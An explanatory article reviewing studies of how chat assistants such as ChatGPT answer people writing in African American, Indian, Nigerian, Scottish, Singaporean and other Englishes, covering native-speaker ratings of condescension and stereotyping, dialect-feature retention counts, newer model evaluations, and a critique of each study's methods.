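# How well chat assistants answer people who write in non-standard varieties of English

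## Varieties of English and what counts as a worse answer

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models, which are programs trained to continue text, to answer written requests in ordinary language. Many people who use them in English don't write the standard American or British English found in schoolbooks. They write other varieties, such as African American English (AAE) or the Englishes of India, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. Researchers have asked whether these people get worse answers than people who write standard English. Measuring this requires some agreement on what distinguishes one variety from another and what makes an answer worse.

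### Varieties and their rules

A variety is a form of a language that a community shares, with its own words, grammar and pronunciation. Many linguists prefer "variety" to "dialect" because people sometimes take "dialect" to mean substandard speech (Scots Syntax Atlas, *FAQs on Scots*).

A standard variety is one that schools, publishers and the state back. In studies of chat assistants this usually means standard American English (SAE) or standard British English. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), who compared replies to ten varieties of English in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, point out that no real community speaks the standard as its rulebooks describe it. A non-standard variety is just as regular but lacks that backing in the settings studied, though it may have some elsewhere. Indian English has some standing in India, and Scotland has its own standard, Standard Scottish English,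 at one end of a continuum that runs to Broad Scots. Fleisig and colleagues reserve "standard" for the American and British forms because those carry by far the most prestige worldwide.

Linguists do not seriously dispute that non-standard varieties have rules. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, recognised the variety that many of its African American students spoke and decided to take it into account when teaching standard English. During the public argument that followed, the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described African American English (AAE) as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and called labels such as "slang" and "broken English" incorrect and demeaning. It also commended the board for helping students master standard English. Linguists can consider two varieties equally good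 as languages and still think that knowing the standard one has practical benefits.

The evidence for rules comes largely from what speakers reject. According to the Scots Syntax Atlas, people in Glasgow can say "they books" for "those books", but they cannot say "they book". AAE has a habitual "be", which marks something that happens again and again. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgins, creoles and other contact languages, contrasts "Sue be singing", which means that Sue usually sings, with "Sue singing", which means that she is singing now. A reader who takes "be" for a mistaken "is" misses this difference between a habit and a present event. Speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but reject the same sentence about a single pool, because a single pool stays in one place and its being there is not something that happens again and again.

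The zero copula, the absence of a form of "be", is the textbook case. Green, in *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*, lists both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" as good AAE. The omission is optional, but it isn't random. Labov, in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, treated it as part of the grammar, and Frassica (2009) summarises his rule as saying that AAE can drop the verb wherever standard English can contract it. Standard English allows "She's tall" but not "I know how tall she's", and AAE likewise allows "She tall" but not "I know how tall she". An exception is "I'm", which almost always keeps its verb.

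The table gives two examples for each of five varieties. The AAE examples come from APiCS Online, and "they books" comes from the Scots Syntax Atlas. Fleisig and colleagues collected the rest from published linguistic descriptions.

| Variety | Example | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | Sue be singing. | Sue usually sings. |
| AAE | Sue brother book | Sue's brother's book |
| Indian English | Mohan is having two houses. | Mohan has two houses. |
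| Indian English | You are going tomorrow, isn't it? | You're going tomorrow, aren't you? |
| Nigerian English | He has money than his brother. | He has more money than his brother. |
| Nigerian English | small-small things | insignificant things |
| Scottish English | He didna laugh. | He didn't laugh. |
| Scottish English | they books | those books |
| Singaporean English | Got two pictures on the wall. | There are two pictures on the wall. |
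| Singaporean English | I got go Japan. | I have been to Japan before. |

Such lists can mislead because many features belong to several varieties, and no speaker uses every feature in every sentence. The zero copula, for example, is regular in AAE, Jamaican English and Singaporean English. Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, in their *Introduction* to eWAVE, an electronic atlas of 235 grammatical features in 77 Englishes, pidgins and creoles, warn that the profile of a variety is unlikely to match any particular group of its speakers perfectly. This is a problem for software that turns standard prompts into "dialect" by inserting features from a list.

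### Informality, typing errors and learner English

A message such as "gonna be late lol" is informal SAE. Speakers of standard and non-standard varieties alike have informal and formal registers. eWAVE's *Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)*, for example, describes speakers who command a range of styles. Studies can confuse informality with variety when they take each variety from a different kind of source. Fleisig and colleagues took their Indian and Nigerian English from personal letters, Singaporean English from text messages and SAE from Reddit posts, and they list the resulting differences in informality among their study's limitations. If an assistant answers a text message more casually than a letter, the genre may be the reason.

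Typing errors are accidents, whereas a dialect feature recurs under the same conditions. Someone who types "teh" will probably type "the" in the next line. It can be impossible to tell the two apart from a single sentence. "He want to see how we talk" follows a rule of Singaporean English but would be a mistake in SAE. Tests with scrambled spelling are also limited in what they can show about dialect, since a model could handle any amount of scrambling and still misread "Sue be singing", which contains no misspelling.

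Learner English is the hardest of these to separate from a variety. A learner's departures from the standard are individual and tend to change as the learner improves. Kortmann and colleagues class Indian and Nigerian English as "indigenized" second-language varieties, which grew up where colonial powers introduced English, typically through schools, and where education and officialdom still use it. Most of their speakers have another first language, but the community shares a stable local form of English, often with some prestige. The same atlas lists AAE and Colloquial Singapore English among the mother-tongue varieties. Learner English and second-language varieties still overlap. Fleisig and colleagues list leaving out "a" or "the" as a feature of Indian English, citing an article in a journal of second-language acquisition. A study that recruits "non-native speakers" or inserts grammatical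 errors into prompts may therefore include some features of Indian English without being a study of it.

### How an assistant learns what counts as helpful

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and standard English, especially SAE, dominates the English part. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on sample requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer a question it might otherwise have continued with more questions. In preference training, people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices as a score, and developers adjust the assistant until its answers score higher. The best-known version is reinforcement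 learning from human feedback, or RLHF. "Helpful" in this process means helpful according to these raters, or according to a model trained to predict their choices. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, add that project managers and paying clients often choose the values that the raters apply. A rater who does not know that "Sue be singing" describes a habit could well prefer a fluent answer to the wrong question, and enough such choices would train the reward model to score that kind of answer highly.

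### Four ways for an answer to be worse

Researchers who study fairness in computing distinguish two kinds of harm. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups of users than for others. A representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans, stereotypes or ignores a group, which can happen even when the user gets what they asked for. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) instead calls unequal service an "allocational" harm, a term other writers tend to reserve for the loss of a concrete good such as a job or a loan.

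The reported gaps between varieties are of four kinds. Stereotyping and condescension are mainly representational. Misunderstanding and less correct or useful answers are matters of service. For the first three, the questionnaire that Fleisig and colleagues gave to native speakers offers workable definitions, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Stereotyping: how far the reply reflects stereotypes about the type of English in the message, or about the people who speak that way.
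- Condescension: how far the reply treats the recipient as less intelligent, inferior or less important.
- Misunderstanding: how far the reply falls short of showing that its writer fully understood the message. (The form words this positively, as "comprehension".)

The form has no question about whether the answer was correct or useful. Most of the messages were casual chat about daily life and had no correct answer. Testing for the fourth gap takes requests with checkable answers, or tasks that the user can complete or fail.

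All four can occur in one courteous reply, as in this invented exchange. A tenant writes in AAE: "I been paid the deposit and they still sending me letters about it. What I need to do?" In AAE, a stressed "been" places an event in the distant past. APiCS Online gives the example "Sue BIN sung", meaning "Sue sang a long time ago", with capitals marking the stress that ordinary spelling doesn't show. The tenant means they paid the deposit long ago. The assistant replies: "Congratulations on getting your deposit! These letters usually go out automatically, so you can safely ignore them. Official mail uses a lot of big words, so take your time with it, and try not to spend the money all at once!"

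The reply is warm and contains no rude words, but it relies on the SAE reading of "been paid", in which the tenant received the money. The clause is ambiguous in writing, but the complaint about the letters should have settled its meaning. The resulting advice is bad, because a tenant whose landlord is chasing money already paid needs to send proof of payment, and ignoring the letters could be costly. The last sentence is also offensive. Its remark about big words is condescending, and its remark about spending assumes something about how people who write this way handle money. The misreading and the offensive remarks are separate faults, and correcting one would leave the other.

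A single reply like this would prove nothing about dialect, because assistants also misread standard English and give unwanted advice to all kinds of people. A gap exists only if writers of one variety get such replies more often than writers of another.

It is less clear whether a reply is worse because of the variety it is written in. Smith and colleagues argue that no single behaviour is correct. An assistant that always answers in SAE adds to the pressure on people to give up their own variety when they use it. One that imitates the user may produce a caricature, and a good imitation would help outsiders pose as members of a community. But an assistant that refuses to write in AAE or Singlish denies speakers who want it a reply in their own variety, which SAE speakers get automatically. The traditional case for a standard is that it helps people understand one another and gives them access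 to education, but Smith and colleagues reply that those benefits have never reached everyone equally. On this view, an SAE answer to a message in Singlish is not in itself a failure. Counting the dialect features that an assistant keeps measures how it writes, but whether that is bad depends on what its users want.

### What each kind of evidence holds fixed

Researchers have looked for these gaps in several ways, each of which controls for some factors but not others. In Fleisig and colleagues' survey, Nigerian English speakers rated replies to Nigerian messages and SAE speakers rated replies to American ones. The raters speak the variety they are judging, but a difference in scores could come from the replies, the messages or the raters. Matched prompts, two versions of one request that should differ only in variety, remove most of that doubt. However, a person or program has to write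 the second version, and if it is unlike anything a speaker would type, the test measures how a model handles odd text. Agreement between two studies is stronger evidence when their weaknesses differ. With every design, the results strictly apply only to the model versions tested, because companies replace the models behind their assistants within months.

| Kind of evidence | Holds fixed | Leaves free |
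|---|---|---|
| Ratings by native speakers | The model, its instructions and the questionnaire | The topic and tone of the messages; each group's own sense of what is rude or natural |
| Analysis of the answers' language | The list of features and the way of counting them | Whether readers mind the changes |
| User studies | The task, or the samples that participants see | Who volunteers; whether people's stated wishes match what serves them in daily use |
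| Matched prompts | The content of the request, and so the right answer | Whether a speaker would write the dialect version |
| Audit of a product in use | The questions that the auditors send | The model, hidden instructions and search system behind the screen, and any update during the test |
| Tests of training stages | The test prompts and the model's starting point | Other differences between one stage and the next; whether commercial assistants had similar training |
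| Trials of remedies | The model and the test, before and after the change | Whether the gain extends to other varieties; what the change makes worse |

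## Native speakers' ratings of answers to ten varieties of English

Speakers of a variety are well placed to notice when a reply is patronising or misses the point. Fleisig and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, collected messages in ten varieties of English, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 reply to them, and paid speakers of each variety to score the replies. The results cover only those two models, which newer ones replaced long ago. They still matter because no later study seems to have made the same comparison with a newer assistant.

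### Messages, replies and raters

Two of the ten varieties are standard ones, SAE and standard British English. The other eight are AAE and the Englishes of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. The researchers wanted varieties with many speakers, different histories and enough published grammar to work from. They first looked to Twitter for text, but after its change of leadership the company no longer gave researchers access to its data. They turned to whatever informal writing they could find for each variety:

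| Source of the messages | Varieties |
|---|---|
| Personal letters in the International Corpus of English | Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian |
| Letters in SCOTS, a corpus of Scottish texts | Scottish |
| An existing research collection of tweets | AAE |
| Text messages | Singaporean |
| Reddit posts in forums for US and UK cities | SAE, standard British |

(The paper's list of limitations counts the Scottish text as social media, which contradicts its own description of the method.)

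The researchers began with about 50 messages per variety, on harmless everyday subjects such as family news or travel tips. For the ratings, they kept a message only if it or GPT-3.5's reply contained at least one of ten features typical of the variety. This is reasonable, since a message with no trace of Irish English can't test how a model treats Irish English, but it made the rated messages more strongly dialectal than the average message in the sample. The rule removed little from the SAE set, where an ordinary "is" counted as a feature. It must have removed more than a third of the Irish messages, because the whole Irish sample contained only 26 instances of the ten features.

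The default instruction to the model began "You are the recipient of the following message" and asked it to write back to the sender, so GPT-3.5 was writing as a friend, a relative or a stranger on a forum, not as an assistant with a task to do. The sample survey form for Jamaican English includes a reply that expresses pleasure at the sender's new home and school, promises that friends will come in time, and lists relatives by name, reporting that they are all doing well. A model can only make up such news. In this study, "understand the input" means responding sensibly to a letter like that one.

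The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and filtered them by nationality. They also asked when each person had learned English, whether they grew up around people who spoke the variety, and who they used it with. They removed 14 people who were not familiar enough with the variety. Each variety had at least 11 raters and about 16 on average. Each rater saw twelve messages with their replies, in random order. Six replies came from GPT-3.5 under the default instruction, and the other six came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under an instruction to match the sender's dialect and tone. At most two people rated each reply, and the study produced roughly 900 rated examples, or about 90 per variety.

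Raters scored nine qualities on five-point scales. Stereotyping, condescension and comprehension are defined above. The question on demeaning content was similar to the one on stereotyping. It asked how far the reply reflected demeaning ideas about the variety of English in the message or its speakers. For naturalness, raters judged how far the reply sounded like something they, their family or their friends would write. The other qualities were formality, warmth, friendliness and respect.

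### The average gaps

On five qualities, raters judged GPT-3.5's default replies to the eight non-standard varieties worse than its replies to the two standard ones. The figures to cite are in the first column below.

| Compared with replies to the standard varieties | Published figure | Figure in other copies |
|---|---|---|
| More demeaning | 25% | 22% |
| More stereotyping | 19% | 16% |
| More condescending | 15% | 12% |
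| Worse comprehension | 9% | 10% |
| Less natural | 8% | 10% |

Fleisig and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in November 2024, and the abstract there gives 25, 19, 15 and 9% for the first four. Their summary for general readers, written that September, gives the same figures and adds the 8% for naturalness. The other figures also circulate, and at least one copy of the paper has the published figures in its abstract and the others in its results section. The difference may come from the 14 unsuitable raters. According to a footnote, an initial preprint still included them, and the effects there differed slightly. If so, removing fewer than one rater in ten moved several of the gaps by three percentage points, and readers shouldn't treat any of these figures as precise to the last digit.

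A percentage such as "25% more demeaning" is usually the difference between the two mean ratings divided by the mean for the standard varieties, so the same gap in points gives a larger percentage when that mean is low. To use invented means, suppose that replies to the standard varieties averaged 1.6 for demeaning content and 4.2 for comprehension, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). A mean 25% higher for demeaning content would be 2.0, a gap of 0.4 points. A mean 9% lower for comprehension would be about 3.8, also a gap of roughly 0.4 points.

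A difference of 25% on one quality and 9% on another could be the same number of points on the rating form. The first percentage is bigger because ratings for bad qualities cluster near the bottom of the scale, where the same difference is a larger fraction of the mean. The published figures therefore don't show that demeaning content was nearly three times as big a problem as poor comprehension. The percentages also depend on the scale starting at 1. If it had run from 0 to 4, the same judgments would have given means of 0.6 and 1.0 for demeaning content, a gap of 67% rather than 25%.

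The percentage is also based on average ratings, so it isn't a share of replies. A mean of 2.0 could come from ten raters who all ticked 2, or from seven who ticked 1, one who ticked 3 and two who ticked 5. In the first case, everyone noticed something faint. In the second, most people noticed nothing, but two found the reply about as demeaning as the scale allowed. These failures would need different remedies, but the average would be the same.

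All five gaps were statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. A sixth significant difference went the other way. Speakers of varieties other than SAE generally rated the replies as more respectful, by about a tenth on average (12% in the copy with the other set of figures). It is odd that the replies were rated both more demeaning and more respectful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters may have heard respect in the replies' standard English. A polite, slightly stiff letter in SAE, for example, can seem respectful to someone who also finds it condescending. Another possible explanation, discussed below, is the way people use rating scales. Ratings of warmth, friendliness and formality did not differ significantly between the standard and non-standard groups.

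### Differences between varieties

The average covers eight groups with quite different complaints. The table gives the study's highlighted results for each variety, for default replies only.

| Variety | Ratings compared with the standard or with other varieties |
|---|---|
| AAE | No more stereotyping than the standard varieties; among the least demeaning; more condescending; clearly less natural |
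| Indian | Among the most demeaning and the most stereotyping; clearly less natural; most formal, least warm and least friendly of all |
| Irish | Among the least demeaning, yet among the most stereotyping; warmest and friendliest of all |
| Jamaican | Among the most demeaning and the most condescending; least formal of all |
| Kenyan | More stereotyping and more condescending, but not at the extreme on any quality |
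| Nigerian | Among the most stereotyping; as natural as replies to the standard varieties, or slightly more so |
| Scottish | More stereotyping and more condescending; clearly less natural |
| Singaporean | Among the most condescending; clearly less natural |

The most consistent result is for condescension. Raters of all eight non-standard varieties rated the answers as more condescending than raters of SAE and standard British English did. If the ten varieties were ranked at random, the two standard ones would take the two lowest places only once in 45 times. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on how many ratings each person gave. The evidence is weaker than 1 in 45, though, because condescension is one of nine qualities and was singled out only after the results for all nine were known.

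In these results, stereotyped replies were not always hostile. Irish raters found the replies warm, friendly and hardly demeaning, but also full of stereotypes. The replies to Indian letters were stereotyped, cold and formal. Fixing the model would require different changes for these two groups, and a single "bias" score would hide that.

AAE was the only non-standard variety whose speakers saw no extra stereotyping in the default replies. The researchers did not expect this, because earlier work had found plenty of bias against AAE in language models. Fleisig and colleagues wonder whether OpenAI had worked on AAE in particular, but say this is unclear. The kind of message could also be responsible, since a short tweet may give a model little to build a stereotype on, whereas a long family letter gives it a country, names and a way of life. The study provides no way to decide between these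 explanations. AAE speakers still did not get equally good replies, because they rated them more condescending and less natural.

### What raters said in their own words

At the end of the survey, raters could describe the experience. Many were pleased, and some were surprised by how well the model did. A Jamaican speaker was "kind of impressed" by how much patois it could follow. One Nigerian speaker was glad that ChatGPT was almost thinking and responding "like people like me", and another had a good time. Speakers of the two standard varieties were mostly positive, though some found the replies stilted, very formal or too friendly.

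Others were less happy. A third Nigerian speaker felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit", a Kenyan speaker found some replies less friendly than others, and a Singaporean speaker called some too formal and a little robotic. An AAE speaker said that AAE speakers are used to adjusting their English to the situation, and that the chatbot's replies seemed slightly off because a chatbot can't do this.

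These comments help interpret the scores, but they can't confirm them. Raters wrote them after seeing default replies and imitations mixed together, so it is often impossible to tell which kind a remark is about. The strongest objections were mainly to imitation. SAE and British speakers noticed stiffness as well as speakers of non-standard varieties, which suggests that some of what raters disliked was GPT-3.5's general writing style.

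### Could the design have produced the gap?

A flaw in a study like this one can add noise, which makes a real gap harder to see, or it can bias the ratings of one side, which creates a gap even when the replies are equally good. Bias is the more worrying problem here.

#### Letters against forum posts

The most serious problem is that the messages in both standard varieties came from city forums on Reddit, while those in the non-standard varieties all came from other sources. In any comparison between standard and non-standard English, the ratings alone therefore can't separate the effect of the variety from the effect of the source.

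The difference in genre could create a gap in the ratings for comprehension and naturalness, and perhaps for condescension. A post on a city forum is addressed to strangers, so it usually contains what a stranger needs to answer it. A letter to a friend or relative assumes years of shared knowledge. To reply, a model has to write as if it knew the people and events the letter mentions, which it can do only by repeating what the letter says or by inventing details. Readers could fairly rate such a reply low on comprehension and naturalness even if the letter were in perfect SAE. A model with nothing definite to say may also offer comfort and encouragement, which can sound condescending.

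Five of the varieties came from the same corpus of letters, so the difference between letters and Reddit posts can't explain why their scores differed. Indian and Jamaican speakers gave the highest ratings for demeaning content, while Irish speakers gave some of the lowest. It is also less obvious why answers to letters would contain more demeaning ideas about a type of English than answers to forum posts.

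#### Different habits of rating

Each group rated only the replies to its own variety, and people in different places use rating scales differently. If Indian raters give higher scores than American raters regardless of the question, the replies to Indian English will look more demeaning even if they are not.

The results allow a rough test of whether speakers of non-standard varieties simply tend to give higher ratings. Such a habit would explain why they scored the answers higher for respect as well as for demeaning content, stereotyping and condescension, an otherwise puzzling combination. But it would also have raised their scores for comprehension and naturalness, and those were lower. The habit therefore can't explain all the results, although it could explain part of the gap on the three negative qualities.

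There is another reason to be cautious about the ratings for demeaning content. On most qualities, the averages for SAE and standard British English were within 0.25 points of each other, which makes them a reasonable baseline. The two exceptions were formality and demeaning content, the quality with the largest reported gap. Two groups who both write standard English, both with messages from Reddit, therefore differed on demeaning content by more than 0.25 points, which is over half of the 0.4-point gap in the invented example above.

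A later study could address this with fairly little extra work. It could ask every group to rate a few shared replies along with its own, to see whether some groups score the shared ones more harshly. It could also have some raters judge replies to a second variety that they know well.

A habit of ticking high numbers can't explain why comprehension and naturalness were rated worse, and the genre of the messages doesn't easily explain why stereotyping and demeaning content were rated higher. It would take both to explain the whole pattern without a real difference in quality, so the study makes such a difference likely. But both are plausible, so the study doesn't establish how big the difference was.

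#### What raters knew

Participants read in the consent form that the study was about how ChatGPT performs for speakers of different English varieties, and that it would look for stereotypes and demeaning content. They then read in the survey that ChatGPT had written the replies. All groups presumably got this information, but it may have affected them differently. Someone whose English teachers mocked the way they spoke has a reason to look hard for an insult, while a speaker of SAE may not be sure what would count as a stereotype about "the particular type of English" in a Reddit post. This could create some of the gap in ratings of stereotyping and demeaning content.

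The question did mean something to speakers of standard English, however. They saw 39% more stereotyping when GPT-4 imitated the style of their messages than when GPT-3.5 did. They could use the upper part of the scale when a reply warranted it, which makes it less likely that default replies to standard English scored low only because raters found the question meaningless.

#### Who the raters were

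Prolific recruits mainly in Europe and North America, so raters from countries it didn't cover, such as Nigeria, had to be living abroad. Living abroad may have widened the gap in ratings by making them more alert to how outsiders hear their English, or narrowed it by getting them used to standard English, so that they mind it less. Fleisig and colleagues say they know of no effect on their findings. Living abroad could explain a gap for some varieties, but it is a poor explanation for AAE, Irish and Scottish English, because Prolific covers the countries where those speakers live. Raters still found replies to all three more condescending than replies to the standard varieties.

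The small number of raters mostly adds noise. Each reply had only one or two raters, so its score is weak evidence of its quality, and the study couldn't reliably pick out the worst replies. These errors tend to cancel out across many replies, but less so across people. A variety with 11 raters can end up near the top of a ranking because two of them were in a bad mood, so the order of the varieties in the table above is much less certain than the overall average. The standard baseline probably comes from about thirty people.

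The significance tests may also overstate the strength of the evidence. Fleisig and colleagues used t-tests, which ordinarily treat every rating as independent, and they don't mention adjusting for people who gave several ratings. Six scores from one strict rater provide less evidence than six scores from six people. Treating them as equal doesn't change the averages, but it can make a chance difference between them look statistically significant.

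#### What the study left out

The messages were letters and posts, and very few people write to an assistant the way they would write to a relative. This limits how far the result generalizes, though it doesn't create or obscure the gap that raters saw between the replies. A person who asks for a recipe or help with a tax form gives the model less material for stereotypes, and may care more about whether the answer is right than whether it is warm. The gap could be smaller for such requests, or take another form.

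GPT-4 replied only under an instruction to imitate the writer's English. Speakers rated its imitations as better at understanding the message than GPT-3.5's, but more stereotyping. These ratings don't show how GPT-4 answered the same people without that instruction, which is how most people used it, so the default results apply only to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked speakers of standard and non-standard varieties to rate ordinary replies from newer assistants. The closest is *The Hrunting of AI* (Li and de Wynter, 2026), which rewrote 1,000 American prompts in AAE and in three dialects of England: Yorkshire, Geordie (from the Newcastle area) and Cornish English. The prompts included general chat, school mathematics, programming and cooking, so they were much closer to what people ask assistants than the Berkeley letters were. Three native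 speakers judged each answer against yes-or-no criteria, including whether it was in the right dialect, made sense, fitted the culture and followed the instructions. An answer passed only if it met every criterion.

| Share of answers that passed | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 96.4% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 79.8% |
| Yorkshire | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.2% |
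| Geordie | 71.0% | 53.3% | 64.4% | 56.0% |
| Cornish English | 58.3% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 18.7% |

The scores for AAE can't be compared directly with the less favorable Berkeley results because the two studies measured different things. Li and de Wynter told the models to answer in the dialect and showed them the criteria in advance, which they acknowledge is not how people normally use an assistant. They included no standard English prompts, so the gap between standard English and the dialect can't be calculated. Their criteria also don't cover condescension or stereotypes, so an answer could meet all of them and still talk down to the reader.

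Some answers failed because they were in the wrong variety of English, or not in English at all. When raters gave this reason for failing an AAE answer, the answer was usually in standard American English, which many users might have accepted. For Cornish English, models sometimes wrote in Cornish, a Celtic language that an English speaker from Cornwall can't be expected to read. The low Geordie scores are more troubling for ordinary users, because raters mostly complained that those answers were inaccurate.

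Their study also indicates how much speakers of the same variety agree with each other. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the three raters scored 0.98 for AAE and 0.96 for Yorkshire, but only 0.67 for Geordie and 0.51 for Cornish English. They were answering yes-or-no questions about fairly concrete faults. Condescension, rated from 1 to 5, is vaguer, so raters probably disagree more in a study like the Berkeley one, which had at most two raters for each reply.

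Other recent work involves speakers or real speech but measures different things. *DiaLLM* (2026) had two native speakers of each variety choose which reply sounded more dialectal, but a reply can sound dialectal and still be useless. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini parts of 100 real conversations in AAE, had them write the next turn, and checked whether it suited the conversation. The models were standing in for a speaker of AAE, however, rather than answering one. It is not yet known whether current assistants still sound more condescending to someone who writes in Jamaican or Singaporean English than to someone who writes in SAE.

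## Which English assistants write and which English users want

GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of the Berkeley messages in standard English, whatever variety they were written in. Fleisig and colleagues showed this separately from the ratings by checking every message and every default reply against a list of dialect features. The studies that have asked users which English they want have mostly asked speakers of AAE.

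### Ten features per variety

For each of the ten varieties, the Berkeley team chose ten features that published descriptions treat as typical. The AAE list included the zero copula, habitual "be" and "ain't", and the Singaporean list included particles such as "lah" and questions such as "You buy what?" Two team members then marked each feature as present or absent in about 50 messages per variety (never fewer than 44) and in GPT-3.5's replies. Their agreement was 0.97 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement. The team averaged the two sets of marks, so some counts aren't whole numbers.

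Feature retention is the total for the replies divided by the total for the messages. The last column gives the share of texts with recognisably American spelling.

| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Retention | American spelling, messages → replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 295 | 230 | 78% | 47% → 52% |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72% | 4% → 33% |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% | 0% → 36% |
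| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 13% | 2% → 45% |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 10% | 4% → 38% |
| Irish | 26 | 1 | 4% | 1% → 27% |
| AAE | 63 | 2 | 3% | 2% → 11% |
| Scottish | 37 | 1 | 3% | 0% → 26% |
| Singaporean | 40 | 1 | 3% | 1% → 14% |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2% | 1% → 23% |

The order of the last five varieties means nothing, because each had only one feature left across all its replies, except AAE, which had two. Irish English is at 4% and Jamaican at 2% only because the Irish messages contained about half as many features.

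The two highest scores are harder to interpret. The SAE list included any form of "be" where SAE requires one, the "-s" in "she eats", adverbs ending in "-ly", relative clauses and comparatives such as "easier". Almost any page of standard English contains most of these, so a plain SAE reply to an AAE tweet would also have scored well on the SAE list. The British list had the same problem, since only one of its ten items, vocabulary such as "loo" and "flat", sets British English apart from American. The method also compares totals, so a new "-s" in one reply can make up for a lost one in another. The replies to SAE messages had slightly more of these endings than the messages did (47.5 against 45). The 78% therefore mostly reflects that GPT-3.5 writes standard English, and the contrast between 78% and 3% greatly overstates how much more closely it mirrors Americans' English.

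Vocabulary gives a fairer comparison, because British words are as easy to drop as Indian or Scottish ones.

| Feature | Count in messages | Count in replies |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive British words | 32.5 | 16.5 |
| Words borrowed into Indian English | 17 | 7 |
| Words borrowed into Kenyan English | 19.5 | 5 |
| Distinctive AAE words | 16 | 2 |
| Words borrowed into Scottish English | 21.5 | 1 |
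| Missing "a" or "the", Kenyan | 31.5 | 2.5 |
| Missing "a" or "the", Indian | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero copula, AAE | 15.5 | 0 |
| Zero copula, Singaporean | 9 | 0 |

In this comparison, GPT-3.5 kept about half of the British words, two fifths of the Indian ones, an eighth of the AAE ones and almost none of the Scottish ones. It dropped nearly all non-standard grammar in every variety. The words it kept were often repeated from the message, as when a Kenyan writer mentioned "nyawa-choma" (grilled meat) and the reply corrected the spelling to "nyama choma". GPT-3.5 introduced listed features that the message didn't have only in replies to SAE and British messages.

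Fleisig and colleagues noticed that retention among the eight non-standard varieties rose with the population of the place where each is spoken, and they suggest that a model retains more of a variety that appears more often in its training data. That is possible, but eight varieties are a small sample, and they had to use whole populations as an upper limit on the number of speakers. Subject matter could also explain part of the pattern. Over half of the features in the Indian and Kenyan replies were borrowed words, and it is hard to answer a letter about a harambee, a Kenyan community fundraiser, without using the word.

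GPT-3.5 defaulted to American spelling, even when replying to standard British English. The share of texts with recognisably British spelling, such as "favourite", fell from 45% in standard British messages to 5% in the replies, from 59% to 9% for Indian English, and from 67% to 4% for Scottish English. Most speakers of British English would probably call this a nuisance at worst.

### Newer chatbots

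GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the Berkeley count has two faults. It includes standard features that would be there anyway, and it includes features the model only repeated from the request. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses both. It took 287 requests for advice, explanations, small talk and the like, and produced versions of each in SAE, informal SAE and several other varieties. The scoring of replies excluded quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request.

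Their score compares two differences:

convergence = (dialect in reply to dialect request − dialect in reply to SAE request) ÷ (dialect in dialect request − dialect in SAE request)

Suppose a dialect request uses a feature in 40 of every 100 places where it could occur, and the SAE version never uses it. If the reply to the dialect request uses the feature in 4 of every 100 places and the reply to the SAE version never does, the score is 4 ÷ 40, or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do.

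Kou and colleagues tested five commercial models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5. None scored above 0.009 for AAE or above 0.053 for informal SAE, so someone who writes "gonna" also gets a standard reply. The informal SAE result is a useful control that the Berkeley study lacked, because it shows that the models standardize casual writing in general, not just dialect. British spelling scored between 0.089 and 0.207. Surprisingly, Nigerian Pidgin, a contact language distinct from the Nigerian English of the Berkeley letters, scored between 0.116 and 0.502, which means at least one model answered Pidgin about half in Pidgin.

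A program made the dialect versions using rules and word lists, and nobody rated how natural they were, so the models might respond differently to real AAE. The scores for spelling and Pidgin also use a slightly different formula, based on features per 100 words. Still, the near-zero score in all five models agrees with the Berkeley result for AAE, although the two studies used different texts and counting methods.

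The models write standard English by default, but they can produce features of other varieties when told to. When Kou and colleagues told OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, that the user wrote in AAE and that it should reply in the same variety, it produced AAE features at 57% of the rate found in real AAE text, compared with 1% without the instruction.

### Telling the model to match the user

Fleisig and colleagues tried such an instruction in the imitation condition of their ratings survey, where they told the models to match the sender's "dialect, formality, and tone".

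On average across all ten varieties, raters found GPT-3.5's imitations 9% more stereotyping than its default replies and 6% worse at showing that the message had been understood. They also found them 14% less formal, which some people might welcome. No other quality changed significantly. Speakers of standard and non-standard varieties reported much the same changes, so the harm wasn't limited to non-standard varieties.

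GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension and 6% higher for both warmth and friendliness. They also scored higher for comprehension than GPT-3.5's default replies. But raters found them 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's imitations. Because there were no default replies from GPT-4 for comparison, the 18% difference doesn't measure how imitation affected stereotyping in GPT-4.

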